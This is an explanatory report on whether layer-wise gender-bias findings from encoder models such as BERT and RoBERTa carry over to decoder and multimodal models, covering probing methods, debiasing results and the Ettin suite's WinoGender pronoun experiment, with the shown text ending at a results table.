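# Gender bias in decoder and multimodal language models: do the findings from encoder models carry over?

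## Encoders, decoders, multimodal models and what it means to encode gender

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It also picks up the habits of the people who wrote that text, such as calling nurses "she" and pilots "he". Researchers have studied this as gender bias for about ten years. Much of what they know about where models represent gender comes from encoders, the family that includes Google's BERT. Most of today's chatbots and writing assistants use a different family, decoders, and many are multimodal, meaning they also accept images or sound.

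Whether the encoder results hold for decoders and multimodal models is an open question. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measures gender layer by layer in several encoders and, in its limitations, calls for future work to check the findings in these other models. To follow the attempts to do so, a reader needs to know roughly how the models work and what people mean when they say that a model "encodes" gender.

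### Tokens, layers and hidden states

All the language models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Before a transformer processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a list of 30,000 tokens. The model stores one vector (a row of numbers) for each token on the list and looks up the vectors for those in the sentence.

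The vectors then go through a stack of layers. BERT came in two sizes, one with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the other with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In every layer, an attention step computes how much weight each token should give to the other tokens it has access to, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to that token's vector. A small feed-forward network then works on each token separately and adds its own output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

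h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, h′(ℓ) for the vectors once attention has made its addition, and MLP for the feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. If each word of "The nurse said that she was tired" is one token, the smaller BERT produces 84 hidden states for the sentence, seven for each of its 12 layers, and a researcher looking for gender in the model has to choose which to examine. The plus signs in the formula mean that each layer adds to the existing vector, so a trace of the word "she" from the input can remain in the last layer, whether or not any later step uses it.

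### What separates an encoder from a decoder

In an encoder, each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and to what stands on its left. Devlin and colleagues note that the name "decoder" goes with the left-only version because that version can generate text: it never depends on words that do not exist yet. For the example sentence the difference looks like this:

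| Hidden state at | Tokens that can influence it in an encoder | Tokens that can influence it in a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | all seven | The, nurse |
| she | all seven | The, nurse, said, that, she |
| tired | all seven | all seven |

Adding layers does not get around the restriction, since no layer of a decoder moves anything leftward.

Suppose a researcher finds a female signal in the hidden state at "nurse". In a decoder, the signal can only come from the word "nurse" itself, since the only earlier word, "The", carries no gender information. It therefore reflects something the model learned about nurses. In an encoder, the signal may just be copied from the "she" three words later. The same measurement supports a claim about stereotypes in the decoder but may not support one in the encoder. Studies of decoders often measure at the last token instead, which is the only position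 with access to the whole sentence.

The training objective also differs. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them. They replaced 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so without masking a token could reach its own prediction through its neighbours, which would make the task trivial. A decoder does not have this problem. It predicts the next token at every position, and the text supplies the answer.

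Both objectives teach gender associations in much the same way. An encoder has to fill in the masked pronoun in "The nurse said that … was tired", and a decoder has to continue "The nurse said that". In each case, "nurse" is the best available clue. If the training text pairs nurses with "she" more often than with "he", learning this will improve the model's predictions.

Encoders and decoders used to be hard to compare because the models also differed in size, data and training recipe. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in attention pattern and objective.

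Developers usually train a decoder further after this first stage, called pretraining, before releasing it as a product. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with suitable answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. Training on human preferences then uses pairs of answers, one of which people marked as better, to make the model more likely to produce answers of the preferred kind.

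### How an image gets into a language model

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, according to *BtsPruner* (2026). *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors. The connector, often a small network of a few layers, converts each one into a vector of the same length as a word vector so that it fits the language model. The converted vectors go before the vectors for the user's text, and the language model processes them all as one sequence, so text tokens can attend to image tokens.

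In the simplest recipe, training on captioned images changes only the connector. The language model, a decoder, keeps the gender associations it learned from text, and the image encoder keeps whatever it learned from its own training images. A gendered answer about a photograph could come from either of them, or from the captions used to train the connector.

A finding such as "gender is strongest in the last layers" is harder to carry over to multimodal models, because an image token in layer 1 is not at the same stage of processing as a word in layer 1. Krojer and colleagues found evidence that image vectors, when they enter the language model, most resemble the hidden states that text reaches only in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16.

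### Three things that go by the name of gender bias

Gender information is anything in a hidden state from which one could recover a person's stated gender. In "The woman said that she was tired", the words "woman" and "she" state the gender, and any model that processes the sentence will encode it. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls this factual gender. It is often harmless and sometimes necessary. In "The woman thanked the man because she had been lost", a model needs the genders of the two people to resolve "she", and using them involves no stereotype. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) adds that the need is greater in languages such as German, Czech and Russian, which mark gender on many more words than English does.

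A gender association links a gender to something that does not state it. For example, "nurse" does not specify a person's gender, yet a model may place the word closer to "she" than to "he". Gender associations measured in hidden states are called encoded bias, or intrinsic bias. Encoded bias is easy to confuse with gender information. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, for instance, define a layer as biased if a person's gender is markedly easier to extract from it than from an untrained copy of the same network. In the terms used here, this measures gender information, and a high value could come from an explicit "she" in the text.

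Expressed bias, or extrinsic bias, is bias in a model's output, such as the pronoun it writes or the candidate it recommends. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3, an open decoder, write thousands of short life stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender, and used a second model to label the gender each story implied. The share of female workers was higher in the stories than in US labour statistics, except in the most heavily male jobs. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female worker were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a last stage of reinforcement learning. The pretrained model needed a differently worded prompt, which may explain some of the first increase, but the later stages all used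 the same prompt and the odds still rose. The pretrained model's occupational stereotypes persisted, so a model's output can overrepresent women on average while the differences between occupations still follow the stereotype.

A model's answer can also contradict the associations in its hidden states. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) reports that models often have a female association for a pictured worker in their hidden states but still answer "male".

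Stereotyped gender associations appear hard to remove from a language model without also damaging its handling of factual gender. Veloso and Schütze tested how separate the two are in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. For each of a set of gender tasks, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that recovers at least 80% of the model's behaviour on the task. They then ran the circuit for one task on the prompts of another. In Llama, the circuit for naming a person's gender from a stereotyped word ("nurse") fully recovered the model's performance at naming it from a pronoun. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotyped predictions also sharply reduced the models' ability to get factual gender right. *DiFair* (2023), a test set that scores both gender neutrality and the use of factual gender, had already shown a similar problem in masked-word models. Debiasing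 methods made them more neutral where neutrality was right, but less accurate where the sentence specified a gender.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers most often train a probe to find out what a hidden state contains. They run a model on many labelled texts, such as biographies of people whose gender is on record, and store the hidden states from one layer. Without changing the model, they then train a small separate classifier to predict gender from the stored vectors and test it on new biographies. The simplest classifier multiplies the vector by learned weights and adds a constant. If the classifier predicts well, the layer contains gender information, and repeating the test for each layer shows how this varies from the bottom of the model to the top. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used minimum description length probing, which also measures how easily a classifier can extract the information.

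A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the fact that the probe is trained separately from the model, on stored hidden states and without using the model's own predictions. A model that sorts biographies by occupation may encode "she" in every layer without using it to choose an occupation. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be used only to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

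An intervention is such a test. The researcher changes a hidden state while the model is running and watches the output. One way is to erase. If a probe has found a direction w along which female and male examples separate, subtracting from the hidden state h its component along w gives

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and this vector no longer differs by gender along w. Another way is to swap. Run the model on "The woman said that" and save the hidden state at "woman" in some layer. Run it again on "The man said that", put the saved vector in place of the one at "man", and check whether "she" has become more likely as the next word. If it has, the later layers do use something in that vector. Since the whole vector carries more than gender, a stricter version swaps only the component along w.

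A null result is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold the same information in several places. Erasing one copy may then change nothing, even though the model relies on that information.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) combined measurement with intervention. They computed an "expertise" direction by taking the average hidden state for sentences in which users present themselves as experts and subtracting the average for sentences in which they present themselves as novices. Then they added or subtracted this vector while three decoders judged 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without the vector, 74.6% with it added and 24.8% with it subtracted. For Llama-3-8B, subtracting the vector cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. These results are good evidence that hiring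 answers depend on this direction.

The link to gender is less firm. Fuentes and Mueller also measured how far a user's hidden state moves along the direction when the user mentions being a woman or a man, and they list gender among the attributes that shift it. But they report no significant gender or race differences when averaging over 20 professions, and the significant gaps between demographic groups appear within particular professions.

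### Where each kind of model is at work

Encoders are still widely used, though they are no longer fashionable. Weller and colleagues report that the smaller BERT was downloaded 90 million times from one model-sharing site in March 2025. They also found that encoders still beat decoders of similar size at classification and search. On one standard test of classifying sentence pairs, their encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while their decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar point to search when explaining why gender in hidden states matters. A system that matches résumés to a vacancy by comparing vectors should not let gender affect the match, and when a search model picks the documents a chatbot uses to compose its answer, any skew in the selection passes into the answer.

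Decoders and multimodal models produce the answers themselves. They write, give advice and describe photographs, and Gadhia and colleagues note that employers use them to help screen job candidates. Decoders are also taking on search and text comparison, which are typical encoder tasks. The top models in public rankings for these tasks now have seven billion parameters or more, and Weller and colleagues attribute their lead to developers adapting large decoders because encoders of that size were lacking. An employer's résumé search may therefore already run on a decoder that generates no text, and the measurements on BERT do not automatically apply to that decoder either.

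## The encoder study: gender across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar presented their study at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in May 2025. They wanted to find out which layers of an encoder a person's gender is easiest to extract from, and whether debiasing or further training changes this. Their main results are compression scores, which need some explanation.

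### How minimum description length probing works

Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy, which doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a layer from which a probe predicted arbitrary labels more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%). The paper's method accounts for effort as well as accuracy by scoring a probe on how few bits it needs to send the labels. The arbitrary labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech.

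Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have one layer's hidden states for many biographies, but only the sender has the gender labels.

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any coding. With two classes, each label costs one bit.
2. Both sides train a probe on these labels. They have agreed on the starting values and the training procedure, so they end up with identical probes and never have to send the probe itself.
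3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, one bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and go back to step 3, until no labels remain.

The total cost is the online code length:

L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | hidden states of block i+1)

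Here n₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Sending all n labels without a probe would take n log₂ K bits, the uniform code length. Compression is the uniform code length divided by the online code length.

For example, 1,000 gender labels take 1,000 bits uncoded. Suppose the first 100 take 100 bits, and the probe then predicts well enough to send the other 900 in 90 bits, or 0.1 bits each. The online length is 190 bits and the compression is 1,000 / 190, or about 5.3. A probe that learned nothing would score about 1, and one that assigned high probability to wrong labels could score below 1.

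Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print the ratio inverted, as online length over uniform length. This must be an error, because a useful probe would then score between 0 and 1, and they report values above 20. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, give the ratio as uniform over online, which is consistent with those values.

Differences between high scores look larger than they are because the online length is in the denominator. Going from a compression of 2 to 4 saves 250 bits per 1,000 labels, while going from 12 to 24 saves only 42.

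### The biographies and the models

The labelled texts come from *Bias in Bios*, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built to study gender bias in automated recruiting. They searched a large crawl of the web for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. The original collection has 397,340 biographies; Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used a version with 396,347.

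The study probed BERT-base (12 layers), BERT-large (24 layers), RoBERTa-base (a retrained variant of BERT) and JINA Embeddings (a newer encoder popular in search systems). It also tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and a smaller JINA model, and reports similar results for both but doesn't show them. As a baseline, it repeated the measurement for every layer on a network of the same design with random weights. It gives no figure for how far a layer must exceed this baseline to count as biased.

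### Gender information falls, then rises to the last layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that in all the models, compression falls from layer to layer, reaches its lowest point fairly close to the end, and then rises to its maximum in the last layer. That maximum is about 23 in both sizes of BERT and about 10 in RoBERTa-base. The RoBERTa figure agrees with the earlier measurement of 10.12 in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, for which Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) probed the same model on the same biographies.

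The rise in gender information in the final layers is clearer than the pattern in the earlier ones. In their main analysis, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar find little gender information in the first layers of BERT-base and a lot in the first layers of BERT-large. Later they place gender mostly in "the initial and final layers" of the models, and later still they say that the lower layers of all the models hold little. These statements cannot all be right, so the early layers are a poor basis for comparison with decoders.

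At the lowest point, gender is easier to extract from the random network than from the trained one. A probe can extract gender from a network with random weights because the network still passes its input along, so texts containing "she" and texts containing "he" produce different vectors. Voita and Titov found that all the randomly initialised layers of an older language model gave the same code length. If that also holds for BERT, the fall and rise come from training rather than from the stacking of layers.

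A different measurement on BERT-base shows no concentration at the end of the model. Each layer's attention step has several attention heads working in parallel, 144 in the whole model. *Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much each head contributes to a standard gender association score, which compares how close words such as "emotional" lie to female and to male words. Heads that strengthen the association appeared across all layers. The two results are compatible, since Yang and colleagues computed the score from the final layer's output, where the contributions of earlier heads can add up. But they suggest that the layer where gender is easiest to read need not be the layer that produces the stereotype.

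### Did the biographies state the person's gender?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count any gender information that can be extracted as bias, so what their scores mean depends on whether the biographies contained words such as "she" and "he".

According to Microsoft's instructions for rebuilding the dataset, each record has a raw text and a scrubbed text without the person's name and obvious gender words, and the gender labels come from the pronouns in the biography. A probe on the raw text therefore predicts the label from hidden states computed on the same words that determined it.

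Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not say whether they used the original biographies or the scrubbed ones, which have names and pronouns removed, but their scores leave little doubt that they used the originals. When a two-class probe gets a label wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so that label takes at least one bit to encode. A compression of 23 means that 1,000 labels take about 43 bits in total, so the probe can have been wrong at most 43 times, which puts its accuracy above 95%. The best gender classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on scrubbed biographies reached 68.2%. They used older kinds of model and gave every occupation equal numbers of women and men, so that occupation gave no clue to gender. BERT would probably do better on scrubbed biographies without this balancing, but it seems unlikely to reach 95% without pronouns or names.

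Orgad and colleagues also measured a compression of 5.61 in a RoBERTa with random weights, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 80% or more. An untrained network has learned no stereotypes, so nearly all of this compression must come from words that differ between women's and men's biographies.

The layer pattern is therefore best read as a measure of how accessible a stated gender is at each layer. It does not show how strongly any layer associates women with nursing. Rerunning the experiment on the scrubbed field would come closer to measuring that association, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found that explicit clues such as "husband" and "mother" still helped to predict gender after scrubbing.

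Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe that comes closer to measuring gender association. They took sentences about two people identified by profession, masked the pronouns, and trained the probe to predict from a profession word's hidden state whether the profession is stereotypically female or male. They tested it only on professions it had not seen. For pretrained RoBERTa the compression was 0.96, slightly worse than sending the labels without a probe. The test is hard because there are few professions to learn from, and the low score does not prove that RoBERTa has no such associations. Still, the same model scored 10.12 on the biographies, so a high score there is very weak evidence about stereotypes of this kind.

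### Debiasing during and after pretraining

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four debiasing methods:

- CDA trains the model on text in which gendered words have been swapped.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. A higher rate than usual is meant to keep the model from relying on narrow correlations, including those between gender and occupation.
- Orthogonal projection removes the gender-related component from the model's vectors.
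- ADELE leaves the original weights alone and trains small added modules, known as adapters, on CDA text.

CDA and dropout can be applied during or after pretraining, while projection and adapters are always applied after it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared the two timings only for BERT-large.

They also scored the models on three bias benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so the ideal score is 50. StereoSet combines a similar test with a check that the model still prefers sensible sentences, and DiFair provides a gender neutrality score. The ideal on both is 100. The table combines these scores with the last-layer compression values that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report, and the bits column is calculated from those values.

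| Model | Debiasing | Last-layer compression | Bits per 1,000 labels | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | none | 23.08 | 43 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| BERT-large | CDA during pretraining | 11.98 | 83 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| BERT-large | CDA afterwards | 20.34 | 49 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |
| BERT-base | none | 23.47 | 43 | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 |
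| BERT-base | dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 41 | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 |

CDA during pretraining had by far the largest effect on the hidden states, cutting compression by about half. Even so, 83 bits per 1,000 labels means that the probe still got gender right more than nine times out of ten. This would be expected if the biographies contain pronouns, because swapping "he" and "she" in the training text weakens the link between gender and occupation, but the model still has to process the pronouns. The study also has only one model per condition. The debiased BERT-large was pretrained separately, and there is no second ordinary BERT-large to show how much two pretraining runs differ anyway.

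CDA after pretraining changed the hidden states much less than CDA throughout, but its neutrality score on DiFair is just as good. On this benchmark alone, the two methods would seem equally thorough. In BERT-base, dropout improved all three benchmark scores while compression rose slightly, by two bits per 1,000 labels. That increase could be noise, but there is no sign of a decrease.

Debiasing improved most of the benchmark scores, but the three benchmarks did not always give the same result. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write that every debiased model improved on at least two of them, but RoBERTa-base with ADELE improved only on CrowS-Pairs and got worse on the other two. CDA after pretraining moved BERT-large's CrowS-Pairs score slightly further from the ideal.

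Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) report a larger improvement in outputs in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. They continued the pretraining of several encoders on CDA text and measured differences in the probabilities of masked gendered words in sentences about professions. In BERT-base, the bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". In BERT-large, the score for "male" and "female" fell from 1.82 to 0.10. They did not measure hidden states. CDA after pretraining left most of the gender information in place in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's BERT-large, so the same may be true of these models.

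The idea that debiasing might leave the bias in hidden states unchanged, or even increase it, goes back to Mendelson and Belinkov, whose work inspired the encoder study. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share the same words. Several training methods successfully discouraged this shortcut. One raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0% on test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but compression for word overlap also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9. A plausible reason is that a model has to detect a misleading cue to discount it. This may not apply to gender, since word overlap is a quirk of the training data and not a social stereotype. Orgad and colleagues found that some gender debiasing methods raised compression and others lowered it.

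### Model size and architecture

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also conclude that larger models store more gender information and that the benchmarks support this, but their own results hardly support that conclusion. In the last layer, BERT-base scores slightly higher than BERT-large. BERT-large scores as less biased than BERT-base on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and as more biased only on DiFair. BERT-large does seem to hold more gender information in its first layers, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

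RoBERTa-base has less than half the compression of BERT-base. The two models have essentially the same architecture, although Zakizadeh and Pilehvar attribute the gap to RoBERTa's architecture. Hossain and colleagues describe RoBERTa as an optimised BERT, trained on more text, in larger batches and without one of BERT's two training tasks, judging whether two sentences are consecutive. BERT does that task using a special token at the start of the text, and Orgad and colleagues probed this token in RoBERTa. If Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also probed it, which they do not specify, part of the gap may arise because BERT has learned to gather information about the whole text there and RoBERTa has not. Training alone can evidently make two encoders differ by a factor of two, so a difference between an encoder and a decoder may not come from their architectures.

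### What happens after fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune a pretrained encoder before using it, which means adding a classification layer and training the whole network further on a particular task. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned their encoders to predict a person's occupation from the biography, for five passes through the data. Gender compression dropped substantially in all of them, most of all in the last layers, and often ended up below that of the random networks. Orgad and colleagues had also found that gender compression fell in RoBERTa, from 10.12 to 4.12.

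Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning turns the model towards the task and away from gender, and that much of the bias in a fine-tuned system may therefore sit in the classification layer. Gender compression also fell in their control networks, which they fine-tuned from random weights. These networks had no learned stereotypes to lose, so the pronouns probably just became harder to recover from the vectors as the vectors came to represent occupations.

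A drop in gender information does not make the predictions fair. A common test measures the gap between how often a classifier recognises women and men who do the same job. For surgeons, one of the simple classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the men but only 54.5% of the women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so using it to find candidates would widen the existing imbalance. To summarise the results across occupations, researchers correlate the gap with the share of women in each occupation. A high correlation means that the classifier recognises women more often in female-dominated jobs and men more often in male-dominated ones.

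Orgad and colleagues used this correlation to check whether debiasing had reached the hidden states. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the training data: the original, one that repeats examples until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men (oversampling), one that drops examples until the numbers are equal (subsampling), and one without names and gender words (scrubbing). Then they froze each network, discarded its classification layer and trained a new one on the original data.

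| Training data | Gender compression | Correlation with first classification layer | Correlation with new classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The new classification layer brought back most of the bias that subsampling, apparently the best method until then, had removed. The improvement had therefore been in the old classification layer. Compression had been barely lower than without debiasing, which was an early sign of this. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of RoBERTa, without fine-tuning the model itself. Subsampling the data for that layer cut the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16. The hidden states were identical in both cases, so the experiment directly shows that outputs can improve while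 the representations do not.

It also supports Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's view that the classification layer matters a great deal. But the scrubbed model complicates their argument, because it has the least gender information of the four and its correlation is still nearly as high as without any debiasing. Low compression therefore does not guarantee that a classifier treats women and men alike, although scrubbing did improve some other measures of bias.

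Fine-tuning can also increase the gender information a probe extracts. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. Compression, measured with the probe for the stereotypical gender of professions, rose from 0.96 to 1.98. When they added CDA to the fine-tuning data, compression rose only to 1.50, and the model's advantage on stereotypical over counter-stereotypical sentences was 2.3 points instead of 6.6. Across the fine-tuned models, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in that advantage, so gender associations in the hidden states and bias in the output tended to rise and fall together in this task. Compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the correlation used for occupation prediction. The two experiments differ in both the task and the kind of gender they probe for, so it is unclear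 which difference explains the contrast.

### Four findings to test in other models

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar name the main limits of their study themselves. It covers English biographies and encoders only, it does not examine gender in combination with other characteristics such as race, and it leaves open how fine-tuning affects bias in other applications. Four of its findings could matter for decoders and multimodal models:

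1. Gender is easiest to extract in the last layer. This held for every encoder tested, but for gender that the text very probably states.
2. Debiasing after pretraining does little to the hidden states. The best evidence is the comparison of the two kinds of CDA, which rests on a single BERT-large for each.
3. Outputs can improve while hidden states stay much the same. This has the firmest support, thanks to the experiments with a frozen RoBERTa. How encoded and expressed bias relate in decoders, which generate text and often have no separate classification layer, is a question for experiments on those models.
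4. Fine-tuning on a task makes gender harder to extract. Two studies found this for occupation prediction, but the coreference experiment, with its different probe, went the other way.

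## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data: the Ettin pronoun test

BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion, so if a probe found gender information in different layers of the two models, the cause could be their difference in size rather than in attention pattern.

Weller and colleagues trained paired encoders and decoders on the same data, which removes most of the other causes of differences between the two types. They point out that earlier attempts at matched training used very little text. They call their models the Ettin suite, after a two-headed giant of Norse myth.

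### How the paired models differ

The Ettin suite has one encoder and one decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same number of layers, vector length and vocabulary, and were trained on the same text. Training started with 1.7 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources, and ended with about 300 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The 1-billion pair got only a third of this because the team ran short of computing power.

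The two models in each pair differ only in attention pattern and training objective. These always change together, so a gap between the models cannot be attributed to one or the other. The models also made different numbers of predictions from the same text. A decoder predicts every token, while the encoders had to predict only the masked ones, which were 30% of the total for most of the training.

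Weller and colleagues then retrained each finished model on the opposite objective, turning encoders into decoders and vice versa, which brought the suite to 24 models. The retraining used 50 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the original amount (the largest models again got a third as many).

### Which pronoun the models choose

The gender experiment uses WinoGender, a set of test sentences from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). Each sentence mentions a worker, a second person and a pronoun that refers to one of them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives an example in which a surgeon operates on a child, and "his" refers to the surgeon if the next word is "affection" but to the child if it is "tumor". The set has 720 sentences built from 120 templates, each with "he", "she" and "they" forms.

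The original task is to identify whom the pronoun refers to. Most of the Ettin models are too small to do this well, so Weller and colleagues had them choose the pronoun instead, which is easier. They used the "gotcha" sentences, in which a stereotype about the job suggests the wrong person. Their paper describes the pronouns in this set as stereotypical, but the project's code page, JHU-CLSP's *Ettin*, describes them as counter-stereotypical, which fits the name "gotcha" better. The discrepancy makes little difference here because the model's choice replaces the original pronoun.

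The table shows the percentage of sentences in which each model chose a male pronoun, then the percentage in which it chose a neutral one. Female pronouns make up the rest.

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder retrained as decoder | Decoder retrained as encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 60 / 39 | 84 / 14 | 84 / 15 | 60 / 21 |
| 32 million | 50 / 47 | 81 / 15 | 67 / 29 | 72 / 18 |
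| 68 million | 51 / 40 | 70 / 20 | 76 / 18 | 85 / 7–8 |
| 150 million | 46 / 48 | 63 / 20 | 66 / 26 | 80 / 12 |
| 400 million | 69 / 23 | 54 / 31 | 68 / 17 | 65 / 21 |
| 1 billion | 60 / 25 | 54 / 30 | 59 / 31 | 60 / 21 |

Weller and colleagues conclude that encoders are much more likely to choose neutral pronouns, and that both types favour male ones, decoders slightly more so. The averages agree. Across the six sizes, the encoders chose neutral pronouns 37% of the time and the decoders 22%, while the male shares were 56% and 68%. Male pronouns were the most common choice in every model except the 150-million encoder. (The announcement of the models, Hugging Face's *Ettin Suite* (2025), puts the neutral share of encoders at over 60%, but no encoder in the paper's figure exceeds 48%.)

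The pattern in the averages reverses at 400 million parameters, where the encoder chose male pronouns more often than the decoder, by 15 points, and neutral ones less often. The 1-billion pair differs in the same direction, but by margins small enough to be chance on a test of about 240 sentences. The evidence that encoders are more neutral therefore comes only from the four smaller sizes. It would be risky to extend that conclusion to the decoders people use today, which are far larger than any of these models.

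Female pronouns were more common in larger models, rising from about 1% to 16% in the encoders and from about 2% to 16% in the decoders. In the decoders, the share of male pronouns also fell steadily until it levelled off at 400 million parameters. The encoders show no such trend, and their male share jumps from 46% to 69% between two neighbouring sizes. There is only one model of each kind at each size, so it is unclear how much of that jump would recur in a second training run.

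*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that the effect of size on measured bias can depend on the test, even within one family of models. Larger masked-word models looked more biased when they filled in a masked word, but less biased on WinoGender, where the paper measured how often changing the pronoun's gender changed the answer. The decoder trend therefore may not mean that bias shrinks with size.

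The pronoun shares also provide little evidence about stereotypes. Suppose half the sentences concern nurses and half concern surgeons. A model that always chose "she" for the nurses and "he" for the surgeons would score 50% male and 50% female, and a model that chose at random would score about the same. Telling them apart requires the choices for each occupation, but Weller and colleagues report only the totals. In about half the sentences, the pronoun does not refer to the worker. The experiment therefore measures something closer to a general preference for "he" than to an association between gender and occupation.

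The totals also pool "he", "him" and "his". *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of WinoGender, criticises the original for treating these grammatical forms as equivalent, since models perform worse on some than on others.

### What happens when a model changes objective

Retraining encoders as decoders raised the male share by 17 to 25 points at the four smaller sizes, bringing it fairly close to that of the decoders trained from scratch. In the 150-million-parameter model, for example, it rose from 46% to 66%, compared with 63% for the decoder trained from scratch. The share barely changed at the two largest sizes.

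Decoders retrained as encoders did not reliably become more like encoders. The 150-million-parameter decoder chose neutral pronouns 20% of the time before retraining and 12% afterwards, while the encoder it was supposed to resemble chose them 48% of the time. The decoder's share of male pronouns rose from 63% to 80%.

This counts against the idea that learning to fill in masked words makes a model prefer neutral pronouns. Perhaps 50 billion tokens of retraining were too few to undo the effect of two trillion tokens of earlier training. The retraining also used a slightly different objective, in which the model predicts a masked token from the hidden state one position earlier, as a decoder does when it predicts the next token. Still, the two 150-million-parameter models that ended up as encoders saw the same kinds of text, and their male shares differ by 34 points. Earlier training evidently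 still affects a model's pronouns after its attention pattern has changed.

### Working out whom the pronoun refers to

Weller and colleagues report results on the original WinoGender task in an appendix. A model that guesses gets 50%. No model with 17 or 32 million parameters did clearly better, so their results on this task don't measure bias. Only the two largest encoders did well.

| Model | All sentences, % correct | Gotcha sentences, % correct |
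|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 400 million | 70.3 ± 1.7 | 69.2 ± 3.0 |
| Decoder, 400 million | 55.3 ± 1.9 | 52.9 ± 3.2 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder, 400 million | 54.0 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 3.2 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder, 400 million | 55.1 ± 1.9 | 55.4 ± 3.2 |
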